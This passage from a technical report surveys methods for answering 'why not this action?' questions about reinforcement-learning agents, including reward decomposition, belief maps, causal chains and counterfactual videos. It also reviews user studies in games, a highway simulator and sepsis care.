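Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone takes the route down only because the coins come sooner than the treasure, so someone who didn't mind waiting would have no reason to prefer either route. Splitting the return by type of reward would show how much comes from coins and how much from treasure, but not that the choice depends on timing.

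An agent cannot recover these numbers from a Q-value it has already learned, because the Q-value gives only their total. Towers therefore has the agent's neural network produce N + 1 numbers for each action instead of one. The network learns by comparing its predictions from one step to the next. For example, its current prediction for the fifth step ahead should match, after discounting, its prediction one step later for the fourth step ahead. Towers retrained existing agents in this way on three Atari video games, and they came close to the original agents' scores, although training ran about 10 per cent slower. Towers, Du and colleagues had already presented the method, called temporal reward decomposition, in a conference paper.

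In some games, the expected reward can be read as a probability. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Towers's agents receive either 1 point or nothing on each step, so an expected reward of 0.8 on a given step means an 80 per cent chance of breaking a brick, ignoring the discount. The predictions for one Breakout position rise and fall about every 15 steps, as the ball travels to the bricks and back. In Space Invaders, the nearest rewards appear as sharp peaks, while more distant ones spread over several steps because the timing of those hits is less certain.

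When rewards vary in size, the split still combines size with probability. A certain reward of 10 on a given step looks the same as an even chance of 20 or nothing on that step, because both have an expected value of 10.

The method also covers only a limited number of future steps in detail, 40 in Towers's examples. If the first reward comes later than that, everything falls into the remainder. Towers can extend the range by grouping steps. With steps in pairs, the drone's downward route becomes 0.95, 1.76 and a remainder of 0.81, which needs fewer outputs but gives less detail. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) start from the same complaint in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, that value functions compress the rewards of many possible futures. They explain an action by the sequence of outcomes expected to follow it.

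A designer could split the expected return by both kind of reward and time step, since Juozapaitis and colleagues note that the two splits are complementary. For the taxi, this might show that all the danger on the short cut is in its first few streets. The drawback would be a larger table, with one cell for each kind of reward at each step.

### Whether the parts mean anything to people

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried their method on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently. The agent gains 100 points for landing safely, loses 100 for crashing, and loses points for using fuel. It also receives shaping rewards, which are extra points that designers add to guide learning. These depend on the craft's angle, its speed, its distance from the landing pad and whether its legs touch the ground.

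When the agent fired its main engine near the landing pad, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The crash penalty hardly counted, although one would expect avoiding a crash to be the main reason. The same thing happened at most other decision points. This surprised the researchers and was valuable to them, because it meant that the shaping rewards were influencing the agent's decisions more than the outcome they were supposed to promote. A passenger in such a craft would get less from the explanation "because of the speed-shaping reward", which is a reason only for someone who knows why the designers added that reward.

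Even with meaningful names, different ways of dividing the reward can produce different explanations for the same driving. Suppose the taxi's designers split safety into danger to pedestrians and danger to other cars, each with a difference of +2. Neither alone exceeds the loss of 2 on time, so the minimal sufficient explanation needs two advantages instead of one. If the designers instead merged safety and time into "journey quality", the difference would be +2 and the explanation would no longer show the ring road's only disadvantage.

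### How far the values can be trusted

All these numbers are predictions the agent has learned, and they can be wrong. An explanation built from them may accurately describe why the agent made a choice and still mislead the user about what will happen.

Splitting the values can reveal such errors. In one version of Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found very large positive predictions for rewards that can only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. They traced the problem to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the neural network during training. It had produced small positive values early on, and these grew because the agent learns partly from its own predictions. The mistake was obvious in the separate values because the predicted value of a penalty should never be positive. A total that mixes rewards and penalties can correctly be positive, so its sign would not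 have revealed the mistake.

Most errors are less obvious. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that advises on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the system finds the 100 most similar cases in its records, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. This forecast is not strictly a Q-value, but it serves the same purpose of ranking options by their expected outcomes. If the cases were spread evenly across the twelve possible treatments, each treatment would have about eight, and one extra death among eight patients would raise the estimated risk by 12.5 percentage points. Choosing the lowest of several such rough estimates also tends to favor one that is too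 low by chance.

In records of 6,928 patients, following the system's advice was associated with results 2.97 points better than those of the doctors' own decisions, on a scale that combined survival with changes in the severity of illness. For patients whose plausible treatments differed widely, the advice was associated with results 1.43 points worse. That difference was within the margin of error, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant. The numbers behind an explanation are least reliable for the patients whose doctors would most want to know why the system prefers one treatment to another.

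### What the agent would do after the alternative

The Q-value of an alternative is the expected return if the agent takes that one action and then goes back to its own policy, whereas the passenger who asks about the short cut presumably means driving it to the end. The taxi's policy might be to turn round at the first corner and head for the ring road. The value of 1 would then be for that detour, and the explanation would compare the ring road with a route the passenger never proposed.

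Towers compared the rewards that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, expected if it fired and if it did nothing. The difference between the two forecasts spiked in one direction and then the other, after which the forecasts merged. Towers infers that an agent that does not fire now will fire a moment later and get the same reward slightly late. The answer to "why not hold fire?" would therefore be that it makes little difference, but only because the agent would fire soon afterwards.

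To evaluate the user's plan, a system would have to estimate Qᵘ(s, b), where u is the policy the user has in mind, rather than Q^π(s, b), where π is the agent's own policy. To do that, it needs to know how the user would continue after b, which it can't tell from her question because the question includes only one action.

Decomposition adds a complication, because each part also rests on an assumption about what the agent does next. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three learning methods that differ in just this respect:

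| Method | Next action assumed in learning each part | What the parts describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | the best action for that kind of reward alone | separate futures that may not be compatible |
| drSARSA | the action the agent took in training, including random ones | an agent that is still experimenting |
| drQ | the best action for the total reward | the finished agent |

HRA failed in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. In the square directly below the treasure, the agent kept moving right into a wall until time ran out, when one move up would have collected the treasure and ended the game. The parts showed that the agent avoided moving up because HRA predicted the treasure and some additional gold for every other move. The part for gold was calculated as if the agent would go on to collect gold, and the part for treasure as if it would go for the treasure, but the agent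 did neither. A user who asked "why not up?" would have seen a bar for gold that the agent was never going to collect.

drQ avoids this. To learn a part, it first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total value in the next state s′, and then moves Q_c(s, a) towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺), where r_c is the reward of kind c just received. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the parts converge to the correct values for the best policy. The proof applies to agents that keep a table with a separate entry for each state and action and try every entry again and again. For neural networks they rely on experiment. In the grid world, the values learned by the network versions of drQ and drSARSA came very close to the true ones.

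### Reward bars in a strategy game

The case studies by Juozapaitis and colleagues were meant for experts, who can use an odd-looking reward bar to find a fault. In 2019, it was still unknown whether reward bars would help non-experts. Researchers have since compared reward bars with other kinds of explanation, such as videos of a simulated car on a highway.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, examined this question in a controlled experiment with 124 people. The participants watched an agent play a simple real-time strategy game. One group saw bars showing the agent's predictions for each kind of reward. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence the agent. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. The researchers then scored the participants' mental models, meaning their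 understanding of how the agent worked.

Anderson and colleagues report that only the group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly better than the control group. A plausible reason is that a bar shows what kind of points the agent expects to lose but not what on the screen threatens them, while a saliency map shows only the latter. Bars alone may still help, since four equal groups would have had 31 people each, and a modest benefit is easy to miss with groups that small. The score also measured how well people understood the agent in general, not whether they understood why it rejected a particular alternative.

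Later researchers have often combined reward decomposition with other techniques. The 2025 survey also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists six such works, including the experiment by Anderson and colleagues. Among methods that explain an action by its expected outcomes, it counts 16 that describe future states and 10 that describe future rewards.

Towers tested predictions over time on 100 people in Britain and North America. He trained four agents to play Ms Pacman with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation and had to say which goal the agent had. For one kind of explanation, the language model GPT-4o turned the expected rewards into a sentence, for example that the agent was likely to eat a dot in five steps.

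| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Videos of the agent in similar situations | 53.0% |
| Sentence about expected rewards over time | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The sentences about rewards helped, but far less than the videos. Participants' confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. The sentences summarized what the agent expected without comparing it with an alternative, so the test did not measure how well people would understand a difference between options when it is split by time.

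### Q-value differences at the bedside

Nagendran and colleagues used their sentence about Q-values in an experiment in a hospital simulation suite. Physicians examined a mannequin, read its charts and prescribed fluid and a blood-pressure drug for a patient with sepsis. They then saw an AI recommendation on a large screen and could change their prescription. Each physician treated six simulated patients. The researchers had made up all the recommended doses, which were safe for four of the patients and dangerously high or low for the other two.

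The screen showed four explanations at once. One described in words the difference in Q-value between the recommended action and the alternatives. The others gave the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important pieces of patient data, and the three most influential training cases. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked.

The physicians were good at spotting bad advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report the decisions of all 38 participants over 228 trials. The physicians were asked whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would for 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. For 92 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, they either said they would stop the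 treatment or asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

The explanations seem to have contributed little to this. The glasses produced usable data for 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) against 704. Nearly all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. The physicians fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. This difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to detect a moderate one. How useful the physicians found an explanation was also unrelated to how much they looked at it.

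The study's design limits what one can conclude about Q-values. All four explanations were visible at once, so their effects cannot be separated. The explanations for a given patient were also the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so a physician could not have used them to tell which it was. A real system would vary the sentence, but if it wrongly assigned a dangerous dose the highest Q-value, a single difference in Q-values would still favour that dose. Showing that difference in parts would at least give the physician something to check, such as a predicted gain in blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high.

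Sivaraman and colleagues later tried showing physicians more than one option. They gave 228 critical care physicians in the United States difficult sepsis cases, with advice from the system described above. One group saw the treatment with the lowest predicted mortality, another saw the two or three treatments with the lowest, and a third saw the one to three treatments with the highest, presented as options to avoid. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

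| Advice | Physicians who chose a best-rated treatment | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three groups did significantly better or worse than physicians without advice. Those who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, even though the recommendation was usually not among the best treatments. These physicians often chose a treatment next to the recommended one, especially when the advice was poor. Physicians given several options to consider tended to pick one from the list whether the advice was good or bad. Some were uneasy when the options conflicted, and one found it frustrating to get "opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

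## Explaining by what the alternative would lead to

A passenger who sees that the short cut scores 4 points worse on safety may still want to know what would happen to her there. A system can instead describe the events each option would lead to, such as squeezing past parked lorries outside a school. It has to predict what would happen on a road it doesn't plan to take, describe this in words the passenger understands, and leave out whatever would happen on both roads.

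*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that covers all these steps. In its example, an agent has to cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the top right. The grid contains a forest, several traps, and a monster that approaches once the agent enters its area. The agent receives a small penalty for every step, a slightly larger one in the forest, and a large one if it lands in a trap or next to the monster. It earns a large reward for reaching the goal.

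### From the user's question to a list of differences

The agent works only with its coordinates, the contents of neighbouring squares, and the rewards, and these would make a poor explanation. The designers therefore choose one list of terms for situations, such as being next to a wall, and another for outcomes, such as being in a trap or at the goal. They train a classifier for each term to detect whether the term applies, and they mark each outcome as good or bad. The agent still learns from its original states and rewards, so the added terms don't affect its choices.

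Suppose a user asks why the agent goes up and then right, rather than right until it hits a wall and then up. The system turns this alternative into a policy by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).

Q_t stands for the values the agent has learned, Q_I for the bonus, and Q_f for the values that produce the alternative policy. At first only "right" gets a bonus, and once the agent is next to a wall, "up" gets one. To make the agent take the user's action b instead of its own choice a, the bonus must be larger than the gap between them:

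Q_I(s, b) > Q_t(s, a) − Q_t(s, b).

For the taxi in the previous section, the short cut would need a bonus of more than 3 points.

The system learns the bonus from simulated experience in which only the user's actions receive a reward. The paper's formula for this reward adds a margin to the difference in immediate reward between the user's action and the agent's. As printed, the formula subtracts in the wrong order, so an action with a lower immediate reward than the agent's choice would get a penalty instead of a bonus. Anyone implementing the method can check the result against the condition above.

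The bonus also fades as the simulated agent moves away from its present state. Its weight is

w = e^(−(d/σ)²),

where d is the distance from the present state and σ is a number the designers choose. The bonus has its full weight at the start, 37 per cent at a distance of σ, 2 per cent at 2σ, and almost none at 3σ, where the agent is back on its own policy.

This partly solves a problem with comparing Q-values, which are calculated as if the agent returns to its own policy after a single action. With a large enough σ, the simulated taxi would follow the short cut for several streets, but if σ is too small, it turns back early and the explanation again describes a route the passenger never proposed.

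Van der Waa and colleagues prefer the bonus to the simpler approach of forcing the agent to do exactly what the user said, because with the bonus the agent still chooses in its usual way. The simulation therefore shows how the agent would behave if it tried to follow the user's plan. The agent can also depart from the plan briefly if that lets it carry out more of the plan later.

The system then simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps, using a transition model that predicts the next state from the present state and action. If there is no such model, the designers can train one separately. Where chance plays a part, the simplest version always follows the most likely next state, which can hide a serious risk. For example, an agent that walks seven steps along a ledge, with a one-in-ten chance of falling at each step, would fall in about 52 per cent of attempts (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52),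 but the simulation would show it staying safe because that is the most likely outcome of each step. The paper also mentions keeping the full range of possible paths, which would avoid this problem but give the user more to read.

Finally, the system translates both paths into the designers' terms and compares them. For the taxi, the lists might be:

| Ring road (recommendation) | Short cut (alternative) |
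|---|---|
| slow traffic | cobbles |
| arrival | children close to the car |
| | arrival |

The paper offers two ways of taking the difference. The shorter one keeps only what is unique to the agent's own policy. Here that is "slow traffic", a useless answer to "why not the short cut?" because it gives the ring road's one disadvantage and none of the dangers it avoids. The longer one, the symmetric difference, keeps everything that is on only one of the two lists: slow traffic, cobbles, and children close to the car. The symmetric difference is the better choice for answering why-not questions, since the reason for a recommendation is often something bad that happens only under the alternative.

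Even the symmetric difference loses some information. A set records whether something happens but not how often, so if the ring road had one dangerous crossing and the short cut had nine, "dangerous crossing" would be in both sets and be left out of the explanation. Marking outcomes as good or bad also doesn't show how much each one counted in the agent's choice. Reward decomposition shows this but doesn't describe any events, so it could be useful to present the two kinds of explanation together.

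### What 82 people preferred

van der Waa and colleagues ran a pilot survey in which 82 people saw pairs of example explanations about the grid world. Some explanations covered only the agent's next action and others its whole policy. Some gave all the consequences, and others only those that differed from the second-best action or policy. For each pair, the participants picked the explanation that helped them more to understand the agent. They then said which properties had influenced them: length, amount of information, a focus on actions or on strategy, and a focus on near or distant consequences.

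People favoured explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The researchers caution that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, which may have made explanations of a single action seem trivial.

The survey measured which explanations people liked. Participants didn't have to predict the agent's actions or explain why it had rejected a route, so the results don't show that anyone understood the agent better. They also provide little evidence about contrast, which wasn't one of the four properties. If anything, a preference for more information is a reason to be careful about limiting an explanation to the differences.

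### What the agent expected when it learned

Simulation shows what would happen if the agent followed a policy now. But the agent's Q-values come from its training experience, and they can differ from the simulated results if the agent saw too few examples or its surroundings have changed. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) wanted to show the future that the agent had in effect expected when it learned its Q-values.

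Yau and colleagues begin by proving that the future an agent expects cannot be recovered from a Q-value afterwards. In their example, an agent moves up or down and then chooses between two actions, one of which earns 2 and the other 1, with no discounting. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, because the agent can earn 2 either way. Someone who knows only that the agent expects a return of 2 cannot tell whether it expects to go up or down. They call this value ambiguity. It also means that no one can work out from the values alone which future states would differ if the agent had chosen the other action.

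This result applies only to inference from the values. A designer who also has the agent's policy and a model of the environment can still simulate both futures, but she would learn what the policy leads to now, not what the agent came to expect during training.

To keep that information, Yau and colleagues record it while the agent learns. For each action in each state, the agent stores a belief map, H, which gives the expected number of future visits to every combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. Each time the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the map:

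H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a)].

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The map 1(s, a) is 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. The rule is the usual Q-value update with the reward replaced by 1(s, a).

As a result, the map always agrees with the Q-value. If each entry is multiplied by the reward for that state and action, the total is

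Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, y] × R(x, y), summed over every state x and action y.

The proof is by induction. The map and the Q-values agree at the start if both are zero, and each update changes them in the same way, so they agree after every update.

The delivery vehicle from the first worked example shows how this helps with a why-not question. Suppose roads A and B share their last stretch, where the vehicle earns its reward of 10. It drives that stretch on the third step by road A and on the fifth by road B. With a discount factor of 0.9, the entry for the last stretch is 0.9² = 0.81 on A's map and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 on B's. To explain the choice, the system subtracts one map from the other:

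G(s, a, b) = H(s, a) − H(s, b).

For the last stretch the difference is about 0.15, and multiplying the unrounded difference by 10 gives 1.54, the gap between the two Q-values. The rest of the difference map is the streets that belong to only one road. The user can see where the two futures diverge and which shared place accounts for the gap.

Yau and colleagues tried this on blackjack. When the player holds 10 and the dealer shows 7, the difference map shows that taking another card makes many better hands possible, while stopping leads to a loss more often. When the player holds 17 and the dealer shows 9, the main difference is that another card would probably take the player over 21. They also tried it on a standard test problem in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. In one position, subtracting the maps for the two best actions revealed two equally good routes. In another,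 the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

The maps can also reveal mistaken expectations. One blackjack agent had learned from a small, fixed set of past games and tended to stop drawing cards too early. Its map showed a higher expected rate of going over 21 than a well-trained agent's map did. A simulation of the real game would not have explained why the agent stopped early, because the error was in its learned expectations.

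The guarantee holds only for agents that keep their values in a table. A neural network starts from random numbers instead of zeros, so the map and the Q-values no longer have to match. In the taxi problem, the difference maps from a network were similar to those from a table but fuzzier. The maps are hard to read unless the states fit on a simple picture, and they overlay all the possible routes without showing their order. Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to concepts that people use, rather than to raw states. A chess program could then explain a move by saying it will later lead to a pinned knight. Yau and colleagues intended the maps for developers and did not test them on users.

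### Comparing chains of cause and effect

A list of future events doesn't show which of them the action caused, or how one led to another. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) therefore explain an action by the chain of effects that connects it to the agent's goal. They worked with a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies and try to destroy their opponent's.

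The method starts with a graph that a person draws. Each point is a quantity in the game, such as the number of workers, supply depots or soldiers, and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another when the agent takes a certain action. The system then uses the agent's experience during training to estimate how strong each effect is. Linear equations were good enough for most of the problems that Madumal and colleagues tried.

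Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it didn't build a barracks. The system follows the arrows from each action to the goal:

| Action | Chain of effects |
|---|---|
| Build a supply depot (taken) | more depots → larger army → more enemy units and buildings destroyed |
| Build a barracks (alternative) | more barracks → larger army → more enemy units and buildings destroyed |

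For a long chain, the system keeps only the first and last links, so the user sees the immediate effect and the goal. It then looks for conditions under which the alternative would have been the better action and compares them with the present ones. Here the agent has one depot, and it would build a barracks if it had three and all other quantities were the same. The system tells the user that the agent builds a depot rather than a barracks to increase its number of depots, and that its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

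This follows Lipton's difference condition by leaving out whatever the two cases share. But having one depot rather than three is a difference between two situations, so in this report's terms the method combines a why-not explanation with a counterfactual one. The sentence shown to the user also omits the numbers. "The agent has one depot and would build a barracks if it had three" would be just as short and much more informative.

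Madumal and colleagues tested the method on 120 people, split equally into four groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent playing. Three of the groups could ask why the agent took an action or why it didn't take another, and read an answer with a diagram. One of these groups got the causal explanations described above, another got a more detailed version that broke the actions into smaller steps, and the third was told only which quantity an action was likely to increase. The fourth group got no explanations.

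The participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They got 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal chain | 10.20 |
| Quantity the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The group with the standard causal explanations did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the group that learned only which quantity would increase (p = 0.034). The group with the detailed version did not do significantly better than either of those two groups. Anyone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching.

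Unlike the survey about the grid world, this experiment measured understanding, and the improvement of more than two points is encouraging. The improvement doesn't show how much the why-not answers contributed, because participants could ask both kinds of question and the scores don't separate them. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. The researchers suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player.

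*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later paper on the same approach, raises a more basic objection. The causal equations describe how the game works, not how the agent decides. They can therefore explain why building a depot is a good idea but not why the agent chose to build one, so the explanation would give a good reason even if the agent had acted on a bad one.

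The later method also trains a decision tree to imitate the agent's choices. To answer a why-not question, it looks for the values at which the tree would have chosen the other action and combines these with the goal from the causal graph. This brings the explanation closer to the agent's decisions, though the tree can still differ from the agent.

The same paper gives some evidence of what people include in their own explanations. Thirty participants watched agents play StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of what they thought the agents would do. They mentioned actions and features of the game most often. References to time came third, and were frequently about a later action that the current one makes possible, such as training soldiers after building a barracks. An explanation that covers only an action's immediate effect would leave out these later actions.

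### Alternatives that fail or cost more

In all these methods, designers choose the terms used in the explanations, and they often have to supply other information too. Van der Waa's method needs someone to mark outcomes as good or bad, and Madumal's needs a complete causal graph. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs only a list of concepts that users themselves associate with the task, with examples of each. The system uses these examples to train classifiers that recognize the concepts in its own internal states.

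The user proposes a complete alternative plan, and the system tries it out in its internal model. If the plan is as good as the system's own or better, the system can adopt it. Otherwise, the plan either fails at some point or costs more, and the system looks for an explanation of the failure or the extra cost.

One of their examples is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to jump over a skull to reach a key. The user asks why it doesn't walk left. The system answers by naming a precondition, a fact that must hold for an action to work. Here, "move left" fails because the condition "no skull on the left" is false. The agent could also show the failure on the screen, but the user might not recognize what had gone wrong.

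The system finds the missing precondition by elimination. It first lists every concept absent from the state where the plan failed. It then samples nearby states where the same action succeeds and crosses out each concept absent from any of them, since a precondition must be present whenever the action works. If no concept is left, the user's vocabulary doesn't contain the reason, and the system can ask for more concepts instead of giving a false explanation.

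A concept may survive this process by accident, especially if it is nearly always present. The system therefore estimates how likely each survivor is to be a real precondition. Let q be the probability, before looking at a sample, that the concept is a precondition, and let p be how often the concept occurs in general. After one sample in which the action works and the concept is present, the probability becomes

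q / (q + p(1 − q)).

With q at 0.5, confidence in a concept that occurs in 20 per cent of states rises to about 0.83, but confidence in one that occurs in 90 per cent rises only to about 0.53, because it would probably have been there anyway. These figures assume that the classifiers make no mistakes, though the full method allows for errors. The system found the right precondition for all four failed plans in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but its confidence was only about 0.5 for three of them, since conditions such as "not on the rope" hold nearly everywhere in the game.

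When the alternative works but costs more, the system explains which steps are expensive and under what conditions. For an action a and a set of concepts C, it finds

cost(C, a) = the lowest cost of a in any state where every concept in C holds.

It then looks for a small number of concepts for which the lowest costs of the alternative's steps add up to more than the cost of its own plan. The alternative can't cost less than this total, so it must cost more than the system's plan. In practice the system estimates these lowest costs from samples, so it also attaches a probability to them.

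Sreedharan and colleagues tested this on versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one version, each push costs 10 if a switch is off and 1 if it is on. Suppose the agent's plan takes 12 steps, including a detour to the switch, and costs 12. A user proposes going straight to the box, with four moves at a cost of 1 each and two pushes at 10 each, for a total of 24. The explanation is that pushing the box while the switch is off costs at least 10, so the two pushes alone cost more than the agent's whole plan.

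The researchers showed 20 graduate students a failed alternative with two explanations. One named the missing condition. The other was shorter and gave only the action that failed and the state in which it failed. Nineteen students chose the explanation that named the condition as more useful, although they rated its completeness at only about 3.5 out of 5 on average. The preference is clear, but the competing explanation was weak because it gave no reason for the failure. The result therefore mainly shows that people want a reason.

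The result for costs is less certain. Another 20 students compared a concept-based explanation with a list of what each step cost. According to the main results, 16 preferred the concept-based explanation, but the appendix gives 14. Only the higher figure would meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

A further experiment tested whether the explanations helped people complete a task. Students played a version of Sokoban without being told that the box would not move until they turned on a switch. Whenever they tried an action that could not work, they saw an explanation and had to start again. The 23 students whose explanation stated the missing condition finished in an average of 44 seconds and about 36 steps, while the 25 who saw a trained agent's saliency map took 134 seconds and about 53 steps.

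The maps did highlight the switch, but they didn't show that it had to be on. The experiment shows that naming a condition helps people learn the rules of a task, but not that it helps them understand an agent's choices, since the explanations were about the players' own failed moves. A separate group of 13 students supplied the concepts for Sokoban, and the researchers wrote those for *Montezuma's Revenge*.

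### The situation in which the agent would have agreed

Someone who wants a robot to behave differently may care less about what is wrong with her alternative than about what she could change to make the robot choose it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) show the user a picture of the situation in which the agent would have taken the action she preferred. This is a counterfactual explanation, but it answers a why-not question.

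Some reinforcement learning agents learn a world model, which predicts how their surroundings will change after each action. They use it to practise without acting in the real environment. Singh and colleagues add a reverse world model, which predicts the state before an action from that action and the state that followed. They train it on the agent's own experience in reverse order.

When the user names an action, the ordinary world model predicts the state that action would lead to. The reverse model then works back from that state to one in which the agent would have been expected to take the action. For example, if a warehouse robot ignores a pallet because it is the wrong colour, the picture might show the same warehouse with a pallet of the right colour.

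The reverse model predicts which states usually came before an action and its result, but the agent would not necessarily choose that action in those states. The agent might have been trying something at random when it recorded that experience. Designers could guard against this by giving the generated state to the agent and checking which action it chooses.

Singh and colleagues tested the pictures on 70 people, who had to work out why a simulated robot kept failing to make coffee. They set the task in a fictional world, where recipes could include lava, so that people could not use common sense to guess the answer. The robot had learned each recipe in a kitchen that never changed. The researchers then altered one thing in the kitchen and recorded what happened.

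All participants saw a video of the robot and four stills from the video. For 37 of them, each still came with a generated picture of what the robot had expected. To identify the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| Change to the kitchen | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
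|---|---|---|
| Needed object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Needed object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Needed object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Unneeded object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| All changes | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The pictures helped with every kind of change. People who saw them also reported more trust in the robot and less mental effort, and they took about the same time. They had the most difficulty when the missing object was not part of the recipe, perhaps because it's hard to believe that a robot could fail for lack of something it doesn't need.

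The experiment made the task easier than it would be with most real robots. The researchers had deliberately trained the robots to depend on one fixed kitchen, so the generated pictures largely showed the kitchen as it had been before the change, and participants could find the cause by comparing two images. A robot trained in many different kitchens might take the user's preferred action in many situations, and the system would have to choose which to show. The participants also only identified the cause. Singh and colleagues hope such pictures will help people rearrange a robot's surroundings so that it does what they want, but they have not yet tested this.

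## A highway driver: shown outcomes against reward bars

When a passenger asks why a self-driving car stayed in its lane, the car could show bars for the rewards it expects, describe what would happen if it moved over, or let her watch both manoeuvres. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz (Counterfactual Outcome Visualization), which shows both manoeuvres in a single video, and compares it with reward bars in two experiments. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) called an earlier version "contrastive highlights".

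Both experiments use a simulated highway with several lanes, where the agent drives a green car among blue ones. At each step it can speed up, slow down, move left, move right or do nothing. The car has no destination, so two agents can drive quite differently without either being wrong.

### Forcing the second-best action

COViz runs the agent in the simulator and records the actions with the highest and second-highest Q-values at every state. It saves the state, makes the agent take the second-best action, and then lets it follow its own policy until the path is seven steps long. It then returns to the saved state, and the agent continues with the action it would have taken. The video shows both paths at once. A red rectangle marks the alternative car, which starts in the same place as the green one and then moves away from it.

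Seven steps is a compromise between paths too short to show the difference and longer ones that mix it with the effects of later decisions.

The user doesn't name an alternative, so the program has to pick one. Amitai and colleagues assume that the second-best action is the most relevant because it is what the agent would most likely have done instead, but it may not be what the user expected. A passenger who wonders why the car didn't overtake learns little from a video in which it slows down slightly. Besch and Gerstenberg found that people work out the intended alternative from what they think could have happened, which may not match the agent's ranking. COViz can also use the worst action or one that the user selects, but the experiments did not include either.

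The method also needs a short list of actions to rank, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. A steering wheel can turn to any angle, so the second-best angle would usually be almost the same as the best one.

### Which situations to show

Amitai and colleagues ran 200 simulations of each agent, which produced far more pairs of paths than anyone could watch. They ranked the situations by

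Im(s) = |V(s_a) − V(s_b)|.

Here s_a is the state the car reaches seven steps after its own choice, and s_b is the state it reaches seven steps after the forced action. V, the value of a state, is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from there. If the two end states have values of 50 and 42, the situation scores 8. If they have values of 50 and 49.5, it scores 0.5 and will probably not be selected. The viewer sees the four highest-ranked situations, apart from any that overlap too much.

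Amitai and colleagues describe this score as the estimated loss from choosing the alternative, but it leaves out the rewards that the car collects on the way. Suppose a driver earns 8 points for every lane change. On one path the car moves left and back again, on the other it stays in its lane, and both paths end at the same point in the same traffic. The score is 0, although the first path earned 16 points more before discounting. The ranking would therefore skip a situation that clearly shows how much this driver gains from changing lanes.

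### Three drivers and a question about each

The researchers trained three drivers that differed only in how many points they earned for each behaviour:

| Points for | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the right-most lane | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Driving fast | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Changing lanes | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Any driver that collided lost 3 points. The collision also ended the simulation, so the driver could earn no further rewards.

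For each driver, participants looked at four situations and judged which of two behaviours, such as high speed or changing lanes, it favoured more. The correct answer was the behaviour with the higher reward in the table. Some participants saw the COViz video, some saw reward bars, and some saw both. In the first experiment, a fourth group saw only a summary of what the car did, with no alternative shown.

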